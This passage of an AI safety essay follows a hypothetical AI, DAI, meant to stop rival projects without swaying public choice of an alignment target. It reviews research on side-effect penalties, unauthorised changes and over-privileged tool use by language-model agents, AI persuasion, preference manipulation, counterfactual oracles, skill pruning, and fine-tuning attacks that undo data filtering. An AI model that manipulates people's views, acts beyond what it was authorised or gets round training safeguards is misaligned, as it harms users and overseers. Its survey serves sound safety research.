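SafeLife, a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions of states, while the early gridworlds have only a few dozen. Its cells live or die on a grid depending on their neighbours, and an agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking past it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

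Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then made attainable utility preservation work in SafeLife with a single extra goal. They didn't choose the goal by hand. A program generated it from what the agent saw while exploring at random. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which its task reward ignored, and compared it with a similar agent that had no penalty:

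| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| Remove unwanted cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The gains vary a lot between tasks, but in three of the four the agent became safer without becoming worse at its job. Turner and colleagues also tried a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state. In the three static worlds, it prevented side effects about as well or better. But in the world where new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. DAI's world also changes constantly, so this result is further evidence against using launch day as its baseline.

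Raising the penalty's strength from the default of 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. There was a useful range between recklessness and paralysis, which is better than Armstrong and Levinstein feared. But the researchers could look for that range by training many agents, and Dave can't launch several versions of DAI to see which setting works. Turner and colleagues also note that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning.

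### Side effects of agents built on language models

Nobody can list all the states a language-model agent might reach through someone's email, so in recent tests researchers list the changes the user has authorised, give the agent an ordinary task and look for any other changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models this way, once each on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment counts as an unauthorised side effect.

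Such side effects occurred in 15.2 percent of runs. They were most common when the request was ambiguous, for example when the user asked the agent to forward an email and two emails fitted the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8 percent of these runs they made a change without asking.

An unauthorised change occurred in 12.8 percent of runs scored as successful, but the scoring treats the goal of every ambiguous task as met, whatever the agent does. Among runs that completed an unambiguous task, the figure is 4.1 percent, which is still a lot for an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

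GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached the goal in about 88 percent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent. Developers have since released stronger models, but these results give little reason to assume that greater capability will make them more restrained. The rate of unauthorised changes was 9.4 percent when the object of the task stood alone and 22.1 percent when it belonged to a structure such as an email thread or a recurring meeting. Almost everything DAI would have to work with has connections of this kind.

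Coding agents can cause more serious damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which an agent completes a harmless task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The user sees that the task is done and has less reason to look for damage. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined reported incidents and rated the damage as high or critical in nearly 60 percent. In one incident, a coding assistant spent eight hours deleting 3,421 lines of working code and adding 555 lines that didn't work. People are more likely to report serious damage than a small nuisance, so the 60 percent figure doesn't show how often coding agents cause serious harm.

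Other tests measure which tools an agent picks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites results from 544 scenarios, where 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* notes that agents do this more often after a weaker tool has failed.

When a tool fails, it is harder to tell whether a more powerful one is necessary. Suppose a weak tool can do the job but fails at random one time in five. An agent that switches to a powerful tool after one failure will do so needlessly in 20 percent of cases. If it waits for three failures in a row, the figure falls to 0.8 percent. Retrying does little harm when the job is to fix a calendar, but DAI may have no time for a second attempt if a rival is about to launch.

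Developers have several ways to make agents more restrained. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tells agents to retry tools at the same privilege level before moving to a higher one, and also proposes training them to treat more powerful tools as a last resort. Instructions alone help only slightly after repeated failures. Labeling each tool with how much power it has reduced needless use of powerful tools in every model where such use was common enough to measure, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards outside the model, including one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

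Such restraint can make an agent less likely to complete its task. In a smaller experiment on 115 tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* made agents follow a confirmation policy. This cut unauthorised side effects by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but the share of goals the agents reached fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Dave would face the same trade-off, and a DAI whose success rate at stopping rivals fell by 13 percentage points might be no use to him.

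### Whether a coarse measure is enough

Critics of impact measures object that designers can't decide which effects count without relying on human values. For example, eggs and vases both break, but physics doesn't explain why only breaking the vase matters. Christiano's doubts about limited AIs rested on a similar point.

In his reply on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts that a rule against unnecessary effects would be coarse, so the AI would avoid some harmless effects and ask some pointless questions. He also warns that an AI with a naive version of the rule would rearrange the whole universe to minimise its "impact".

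The experiments give some evidence that a coarse rule can work. Random goals prevented damage in gridworlds, and one automatically generated goal did so in SafeLife, although none of these goals contained information about human values. Tests of language-model agents avoid part of the problem by checking whether the user authorised a change, which is easier to settle than whether the change was harmful. When three people reviewed a sample of changes for *Task Success Is Not Enough*, their verdict matched the paper's automatic scoring in 72 of the 78 cases where they reached a clear majority. They couldn't reach a majority on some of the others, so whether the user authorised a change, such as a calendar edit, is sometimes a matter of judgement.

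A coarse measure is most promising for large physical effects, such as a flooded city or a seized power station. It offers much less protection to a debate about alignment targets. One sentence to an influential analyst could change which target people choose while hardly affecting the air pressure in Dhaka or prices in Shanghai at the time. If Dave added opinion polls to the list, DAI would have a reason to manage public opinion, for example by arguing people back to the views they would have held without it. Because the penalty could lead DAI to exert more influence, Dave would need a way to remove its incentive to affect people's views in either direction.

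## Keeping the AI out of human deliberation about goals

Dave wants DAI to stay out of people's choice of an alignment target. This could mean that DAI doesn't discuss the subject, that it has no incentive to influence people's views on it, or that it has no influence on those views at all. Dave wants the last of these, but his rule of silence only stops DAI from discussing the subject.

An AI that doesn't comment on the merits of any target can still have an incentive to influence the vote. Suppose DAI's score depends on how often designers hit their target. DAI will score better if the electorate picks an easy target, so it could answer engineering questions within an hour for the team proposing one and within a week for another team. If Dave removed the incentive, DAI would no longer do this on purpose. But some questions take longer to answer than others, and the delays could still make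 a team lose the vote.

### How much AI systems can change people's views

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far an AI can change people's opinions through conversation. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

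| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They then had two coaching sessions in which they could practise against the AI, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

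The AI seems to be more persuasive because it can deliver more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Dave could therefore make DAI less persuasive by slowing and shortening its replies, but an AI only as persuasive as a champion debater could still swing a close vote.

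Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring for ordinary politics, where people vote again, but less so for a choice that an electorate makes once, perhaps in a hurry.

After talking to the AI, 48 percent of people who had initially opposed a proposal supported it. Suppose 40 percent of an electorate favours a target and the rest oppose it. Converting 48 percent of the opponents would raise support to about 69 percent, enough for a two-thirds majority if no supporters changed their minds. The AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade, so the figures show what could happen if DAI started arguing for a target, but not what a silent DAI would do.

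Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They set up two versions of GPT-4o to discuss moral dilemmas, one reasoning from moral rules and the other from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks later. People moved towards the kind of reasoning their version used, and the shift had faded only slightly by the final test.

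In the second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed policies, on subjects such as vaccination, organ donation and gun ownership. Neither version had discussed policy with them, but the rule-based version made people more inclined to judge by moral rules, which in turn reduced their stated willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. The version that reasoned from consequences had no significant effect of this kind on any of them. These estimates cover only the influence that passed through people's moral inclinations, so they don't show how much overall support changed. They still give Dave a reason to doubt that avoiding a topic protects people's views on it. If his rule covered only alignment targets, DAI might still influence people's views on them by discussing moral dilemmas.

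Help with writing can affect opinions too. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier findings that biased writing assistants changed both the opinions people expressed and what they believed afterwards. It also notes that an assistant has to choose which framings and examples to offer, even if it avoids overt politics. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates how such help affects readers' perceptions of the writer and the writer's views. DAI doesn't need to help anyone write an essay about alignment targets, but voters and analysts will probably use other assistants, which Dave's rule doesn't cover.

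### Six questions for a silent AI

Even for DAI, it is hard to say where ATA begins. Suppose people ask it the following questions:

| Question | Does a task require an answer? | How an answer could affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the Condorcet criterion?" | No | It could help someone find the flaw in a majority-rule target |
| "What deal will three bargainers with these payoffs accept?" | No | If the payoffs match those in the parliamentary version of CEV, the answer reveals its flaw |
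| "What would life be like ten years after we launched this target?" | No, if the task is only to implement the written rules | The answer is ATA |
| "How long would each of these designs take to build?" | Probably | Voters in a hurry may choose the quicker one |
| "Does our code implement the rules we wrote?" | Yes | People may take a "yes" as approval of the rules |
| "May this project continue?" | Yes | A "no" may remove the project's target from the choice |

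A narrow rule, which only stops DAI from evaluating named targets, would block the question about life after launch but allow the bargaining puzzle. Anyone who wanted DAI's help with ATA could then disguise their questions as mathematics. A broad rule against anything useful to an analyst would cover voting theory, game theory, psychology and ethics, and DAI would have to guess how each questioner planned to use the answer.

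Under Dave's rule about necessary tasks, DAI answers only what its tasks require, so it can decline the three questions at the top of the table without deciding whether they are about ATA. But the questions it still has to answer could affect the choice of alignment target more than a definition of the Condorcet criterion would. For example, DAI can't refuse to say whether a project may continue, because it must either shut the project down or leave it running.

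A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose one of ten targets has a hidden flaw, and people ask DAI about each. If DAI always refuses to discuss the flawed target and has a 20 percent chance of refusing to discuss each sound one, a refusal raises the chance that a target is flawed from 10 percent to about 36 percent. If it refuses to discuss every target, the chance stays at 10 percent. DAI therefore has to decide whether to refuse based on the question, regardless of the answer. It should also give the same refusal after the same delay each time, since people could infer something from an unusually long pause.

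Researchers can measure whether current models can follow such a rule, but even if DAI refused every time it should, it would still know which target was flawed. A more radical approach is to keep DAI from learning which target is flawed in the first place.

### An AI that doesn't model minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that may model minds only in approved, limited ways. It could still be extremely good at understanding physical objects and technology, which might be enough to stop rival projects. Without a detailed model of voters, it would struggle to choose words to influence them. The restriction also has other purposes, such as keeping the AI from simulating people in so much detail that the simulations could suffer.

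Designers could try to build such an AI in two ways. They could make it detect when a problem is becoming one about minds, and then restrict it to the approved models. Or they could build an AI that doesn't improve itself, have people approve every new subject it studies, and never approve the psychology of persuasion. This would take a lot of vigilance. If the AI tried to open a new line of inquiry about people once a second, somebody would have to check 86,400 requests a day.

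A commenter on Arbital doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and also argues that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This is a good objection to using the design to contain a hostile AI. It is weaker against Dave's use of the design, because even an AI with nothing wrong with it could influence voters by accident.

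An AI that doesn't understand human minds can still mislead people by accident. If it can't predict how voters will react to its report, it can't detect that the report will mislead them. Such an AI can also steer people. A system that learns which headlines get the most clicks can change its readers' tastes without any theory of why they click.

### Excluding a subject from the AI's knowledge

Dave could instead let DAI understand people in general but keep it from learning about one subject, the merits of alignment targets. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) discusses this kind of limit by asking how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything else very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. Because facts are connected, information about the basement would improve the AI's predictions about the rest of the house, so the AI might build something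 that does the same job as a model of the basement without technically being one.

His other example is a brilliant mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime. The mathematician would have to avoid noticing that the digits add up to 9, which shows that 333 is divisible by 9, and would have to be careful when multiplying 3 by 111.

DAI would face the same difficulty with public opinion. If support for a target leads people to buy chips and start projects, an AI that predicts chip sales will benefit from tracking that support, even if it never labels the support as opinion. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had worked out how to build such an exclusion so that it would survive the AI's changes to itself. He added that a partial exclusion might be good enough, since designers rarely need an AI to be perfectly ignorant of one thing and perfectly informed about everything else. *For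 Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* is more pessimistic. It describes an AI that notices a block in its own thinking, suspects that an enemy put it there, and removes it.

Both kinds of ignorance conflict with DAI's tasks, though to different degrees. DAI could find many rivals from their electricity use and heat without thinking about anybody's mind, but it would do worse against people who were hiding a project. It could learn what the electorate has decided without a model of the voters by accepting a signed result from an election commission, but then it couldn't tell whether someone had threatened the voters or bribed the commission. Helping designers hit their target is the hardest task to reconcile with this ignorance, because DAI can't do it without studying the subject that Dave wants to exclude.

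### Removing the incentive instead of the knowledge

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an AI so that it has nothing to gain from changing certain parts of the world, however much it knows about them. The paper calls these parts "delicate", meaning that designers can't easily specify a reward for them and that an AI could easily harm them if it had a reason to interfere. Its examples include a person's political beliefs, and public opinion about alignment targets seems to fit the description just as well.

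DAI's actions can raise its score along two causal paths. An action can give the designers better help, which makes them more likely to hit their target. It can also change public opinion so that the electorate picks a target that is easier to hit. Farquhar and colleagues remove only the second path, by scoring each action as if opinion had developed the way it would have under some default action.

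Let *a* be an action, *d* the default action, Z(*a*) the opinion that would follow from *a*, and U the score. An ordinary AI picks the action *a* that maximizes the expected value of U(*a*, Z(*a*)). An AI with a path-specific objective instead maximizes the expected value of U(*a*, Z(*d*)).

For example, suppose designers with DAI's help hit a simple target 95 percent of the time and a complex one 80 percent of the time. By default, the electorate has a 30 percent chance of picking the simple target. DAI can publish a plain technical report, which doesn't affect that chance, or a slanted one that emphasizes the complex target's difficulties and raises the chance to 90 percent. The slanted report is slightly less useful to the designers, so it lowers both success rates by one percentage point.

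| DAI publishes | Ordinary score | Score with opinion held at its default |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 80 = 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Slanted report | 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 79 = 92.5% | 0.3 × 94 + 0.7 × 79 = 83.5% |

An ordinary AI publishes the slanted report, but DAI publishes the plain one because its path-specific objective gives it no credit for moving voters towards the simple target.

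Under this objective, DAI's score depends on default opinion whether or not an analyst's work appears, so DAI has no reason to suppress the work. An impact penalty that covers public opinion would give it one. The objective also doesn't reward DAI for changing public opinion or for keeping it the same.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective goes the long way round and earns 1 point, but takes the short way if the person has fallen in for some other reason. When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short way. DAI could similarly sway the electorate by accident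 and then exploit the result.

### What an AI disturbs without meaning to

Removing DAI's incentive to influence opinion does not stop it from doing so as a side effect. Suppose DAI can also give a live demonstration, which raises both success rates by one percentage point and happens to make the simple target much more popular. With opinion held at its default, the demonstration scores 0.3 × 96 + 0.7 × 81 = 85.5 percent, so DAI prefers it to the plain report. The score would be the same even if the demonstration made the simple target certain to win, because the calculation ignores the demonstration's effect on opinion.

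Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They tested the method in a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But it didn't stop the drift, some of which occurred even when the system chose topics at random.

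The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides. Lyu and colleagues' results count somewhat against this, because the rule-based AI affected people's views on policy without discussing policy. Hearing from many sides may also protect people less in Dave's world, where DAI has shut down every rival and people may treat what it does as uniquely authoritative.

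Dave also has to choose what counts as delicate. If he protects only public opinion, DAI still has an incentive to influence turnout or the voting rules. Treating the electorate's final choice as delicate too would be safer, because DAI would then gain nothing by affecting it through any route.

Estimating how opinion would have developed is harder. When an action has effects over several steps, no experiment can isolate the part of the effect that runs along one path, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. A behaviourist genie isn't allowed to have a good simulation of public opinion. Designers could instead assume that opinion stays as it is today, which requires a poll but no theory of voters. This assumption becomes less accurate the longer the debate goes on.

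### Forecasts written as if nobody will read them

Answering questions is one of the most direct ways for an AI to affect a decision. An AI that earns a reward for accurate forecasts may do best by making its forecasts come true, so if it predicts that a target will win, it benefits when the prediction itself persuades people to vote for that target. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a question-answering AI without this incentive, which they call a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

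1. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will see it.
2. With some small probability, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone. It waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's reward is S(F, *o*) if its answer stays hidden (event E) and 0 otherwise, where F is the quantity being estimated, *o* is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score for an honest estimate. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the expected value of F given E, which is its forecast for a world where nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which the actual world has no effect on the oracle's reward. *Counterfactual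 Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in an imagined world that the AI uses for planning.

An oracle's published answer can still change what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network had no incentive to influence the companies, and it learned to predict the unread cases almost perfectly. But when people read a forecast that matched what a company would otherwise have earned, the company's profit rose by 30 percent, for example from 6 to 7.8.

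The design also can't answer the questions that matter most for ATA, because somebody has to be able to check the answer in the cases where it stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people go on to test the treatment in those cases. Similarly, to ask what life would be like under a particular target, the electorate would have to be willing to launch that target whenever the answer stayed hidden.

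Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case it can only say yes or no. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but a single "yes" to "Is this target safe?" could decide a referendum. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

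### When the AI can change the people it serves

DAI defers to an electorate whose views it can affect, so Dave has to decide which version of those views counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. An AI that maximises the ratings Bob gives at the time loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that. By the third time it is 100 points ahead, so if it plans at least that far, it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

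Using Bob's original preferences throughout would prevent this, but if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would pull him back to those beliefs whenever he changed his mind. An AI that served the views the electorate held when the AI was launched could lock in those views in the same way.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the AI so cautious that it can do very little. One objective, which they associate with Farquhar and colleagues, is based on the preferences people would have had without the AI. An AI with this objective can still change people for the worse. For example, if Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life, an AI that acts on his ambition will push him into it and keep him there. Another objective relies on a single privileged set of preferences, such as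 CEV, which is Carroll and colleagues' example. Somebody then has to choose which preferences to privilege, which is close to choosing an alignment target.

Dave's ideal corresponds to a stricter objective, under which the AI must let people's preferences develop just as they would have if it had done nothing. In most of the paper's examples, the AI can satisfy this objective only by doing nothing. Inaction is as poor a baseline for DAI here as it was for side effects, because without DAI nearly everyone would be dead and there would be no public opinion to preserve.

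To allow beneficial influence, Carroll and colleagues propose a test that the AI's behaviour passes if it is no worse than inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. DAI would pass much too easily, because a manipulated electorate could prefer manipulation to extinction under every set of preferences it might adopt.

Shorter tasks would not reliably solve the problem. They rule out campaigns that take years to work, but some influence works immediately and does harm that becomes visible only later, as clickbait does. For example, an AI with a one-year task could still write a slanted report that wins a vote next week.

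Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of legitimate influence. If Dave has to settle for an acceptable amount of influence, he can at least try to measure it. He could let a random sample of voters ask DAI questions and compare their views with everyone else's, much as Hackenburg and colleagues compared their groups. He could detect the effect of DAI's answers this way, but he would have no control group for the effect of its actions, because every voter would live in the world that DAI polices.

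## Limiting what the AI is able to do

Dave's rules so far govern how DAI uses its abilities, and all of them leave gaps. He could instead build an AI that lacks the dangerous abilities. An AI that can't hold a conversation, for example, needs no rule against arguing for an alignment target.

Arbital's *Limited AGI* counts the ability to limit what the AI can do among the advantages of a task AI. A bounded job may need only limited resources and limited thinking, so designers can leave out the rest. They would aim for "don't run the search", which is more modest than making sure that a search returns the right answer. For example, if DAI never searches for ways to sway voters, its safety doesn't depend on rejecting every one that a search would find. The behaviourist genie applies this idea to minds, which it models only in approved ways.

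### Two obstacles

Yudkowsky sees two difficulties. The first is that more power helps with almost any task. Suppose DAI has to find hidden data centres. With more computers it could scan more satellite images, and with a better understanding of engineers it could guess where they would build. Most of its subtasks also create an incentive to gain power, so Dave would have to remove that incentive from all of them.

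The other difficulty is that a general system doesn't have separate handcrafted modules for subjects such as cars and planes, so designers can't set its ability in each one separately. The learning ability that makes DAI good at engineering might make it just as good at politics. Yudkowsky is sceptical of proposals to make an AI unambitious by leaving out "drive" or "emotion" for a similar reason. An AI that picks the plan with the highest expected score has no such part to leave out.

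This second difficulty depends on how capable systems work internally, so researchers can investigate it. A designer might avoid it by teaching an AI only one subject, or by training a general AI and removing the unwanted skills.

### Drexler's specialists

The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposes a way to teach an AI only one subject. He assumes a difficult situation, in which AI systems can already improve AI systems, nobody understands their contents, and nobody has fully solved the problem of controlling superintelligent agents. His method separates the ability to learn from what the AI knows:

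1. An AI rewrites another AI to make it as small as possible while keeping its general ability to learn. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length.)
2. Developers copy this nearly empty learner and teach each copy one field, controlling what information it receives.
3. They connect the resulting specialists into a larger system, in which one specialist handles communication with users.

Vocabulary illustrates why the first step might work. Infants start with no words and can learn any language, so a general learner doesn't need to start with a dictionary, and leaving it out saves a lot of space. The learner also couldn't work out the missing words from mathematics. Drexler expects most of history and biology to disappear in the same way, along with any specific plans for the outside world, because such plans have to contain facts about it.

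Dave could teach one copy to recognise data centres from their heat and electricity use and another to disable chips, without teaching either about voters. Under Drexler's proposal, developers could also restart a specialist from a saved copy after a task, so that it doesn't accumulate information about the world from its tasks.

He acknowledges that it can be extremely hard to judge what a system might infer from informal knowledge of the world, and that people could build a risky system out of safe specialists. The second problem seems more serious for DAI, because the part that combines the specialists' reports and decides which projects to shut down needs a broad view.

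Drexler expanded this approach in a longer report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes AI as a growing collection of services, some of which develop further services. No single agent with its own goals has to run them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued against relying on such tools. He expects agents to outcompete them because agents can act without waiting for a person to read their advice, and can learn better by choosing their own data and experiments.

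Competition matters less to Dave once DAI has stopped every rival. But he has to launch DAI before anyone launches the dangerous AI he is worried about, and a team that insists on building specialists could finish too late.

### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Drexler's method requires an AI that can rewrite other AIs. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) study how people might create narrow systems from ordinary neural networks. They observe that the best AI in a given field today is usually a general one, and their first experiment suggests a possible reason.

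In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to compute parity, which is whether a set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input had 64 digits, plus a few more that indicated the task. Four simple tasks each depended on a different set of four digits, whose positions the network had to discover. In a compound task, the network had to compute the parity of all sixteen digits together.

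| Training data | Networks that learned the compound task |
|---|---|
| The compound task and the four simple ones | 27 of 40 |
| The compound task alone | 0 of 40 |

The networks in the second row failed even after 2 billion examples, while those that succeeded in the first row typically needed no more than 200 million. The size of the problem helps explain the difference, since there are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64 but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. A network that has learned the simple tasks only has to combine four answers.

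Michaud and colleagues call this task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. Nobody knows whether stopping rival AI projects is more like driving or the compound task. If it is like the compound task, Dave will have to train DAI broadly and then remove the skills he doesn't want.

### Cutting skills out of a general network

Developers can remove skills from a network by pruning it, which means deleting the parts that seem to matter least for the skill they want to keep. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate compound tasks, then pruned them to keep one skill and lose the other. The two skills were often entangled, and after a little more training the networks could recover some of the unwanted skill, though the amount varied between networks.

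The researchers got a better result when they first trained the network on the wanted task with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero. In the example they show, they could then prune more heavily, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. So the lack of separate modules is an obstacle, but training can sometimes create the separation.

They also compared pruning with distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one's outputs. Pruned networks needed fewer neurons and less data than distilled ones to recognise handwritten even digits. For predicting Python code, pruning and then retraining Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, was much more efficient than distilling a new model of similar size or training one from scratch.

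After enough retraining, deleting parts of the language model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation, since the researchers found no distinct group of Python neurons that they could keep while deleting the rest.

The experiments with digits and Python tested only the skill being kept. A pruned model that writes good Python might still know a lot about Roman history. Dave cares most about the skills that are supposed to disappear, and a smaller model hasn't necessarily lost them.

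### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

It may be easier to keep a fact out of a model than to remove it later. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out texts related to biological threats. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8.4 percent of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents that had been flagged in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

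O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on fairly harmless biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On the original multiple-choice test, a model could score 46 percent by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the answers, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge or common sense.

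They then tried to undo the filtering through fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. For comparison, they used circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of a forbidden subject.

| Attempt to get round the safeguard | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text | Holds | Fails quickly |
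| Fine-tuning on relevant biology papers | Mostly holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Putting a passage with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and a passage together | Fails | Fails |

Filtering probably lasts longer because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much for someone who already has the equipment, but suggest that collecting good enough texts might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

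Dave could filter everything written about alignment targets out of the training data. This might help in Cederborg's scenario where someone gets a tool AI to talk about matters its designers wanted it to avoid, since an AI that knows less about them has less to reveal. But a team that wants DAI's help will give it the target's rules, which has much the same effect as putting the filtered text in the prompt. Once DAI has the rules of the parliamentary version of CEV, it can find the flaw with a few lines of arithmetic.

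Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of learning than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic and other harmful text did not consistently make models more resistant to fine-tuning attacks. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Judging alignment targets takes some facts but mostly reasoning about bargaining, voting and what people care about. A filter broad enough to remove all of this could leave DAI unable to do its job.

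### How little can a useful summary reveal?

Dave could also restrict the information DAI receives, following the principle of least privilege. A separate program would summarize the raw data about each computing site, keeping only what DAI needs to classify the site. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that in many realistic cases no useful summary can be this selective.

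Let Y be the label that the task requires, such as "competing AI project" or "other", and let Z be the summary. Knowing Y may already reveal something about another attribute, S. If most large projects favour one alignment target, for example, a label based on size partly reveals the target. Stadler and colleagues call this unavoidable part "fundamental leakage" and ask only that Z reveal nothing further. They measure any further leakage as

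leakage(S) = log₂(Pr[guess S correctly from Z and Y] / Pr[guess S correctly from Y alone]),

assuming the best possible guesser. A summary satisfies the principle at level γ if no attribute leaks more than γ. One of their measures of usefulness has the same form:

usefulness = log₂(Pr[guess Y correctly from Z] / Pr[guess Y correctly with no data]).

By the theorem, if the data never rule out any label completely, the usefulness of a summary that satisfies the principle at level γ can't exceed γ.

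Suppose half of all sites belong to competing AI projects, and the summary raises the share of sites that DAI classifies correctly from 50 percent to 90 percent, a factor of 1.8. There must then be some attribute that a perfect guesser could infer at least 1.8 times as accurately from the summary and the label as from the label alone.

The theorem doesn't identify this attribute. It could be trivial, but experiments suggest that it can be sensitive. Using 13,143 photographs of faces, Stadler and colleagues trained networks to recognise traits such as smiling. For each of the 12 traits they used as a task, the network's internal summary leaked more about at least one other trait than it contributed to the task. The summary for smiling, for instance, helped reveal whether a person was white. When the researchers trained a network to hide the trait that leaked most, another trait leaked instead.

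If the data fully determine the label, however, the program can send only the label. For example, a count of graphics chips shows whether a site has more than four, so a sensor could send DAI a yes or no. Deciding whether a site belongs to a competing AI project often takes judgement, and a summary that helps DAI decide will also reveal something else, possibly which alignment target the project favours. This gives Dave another reason to prefer crude definitions.

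### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

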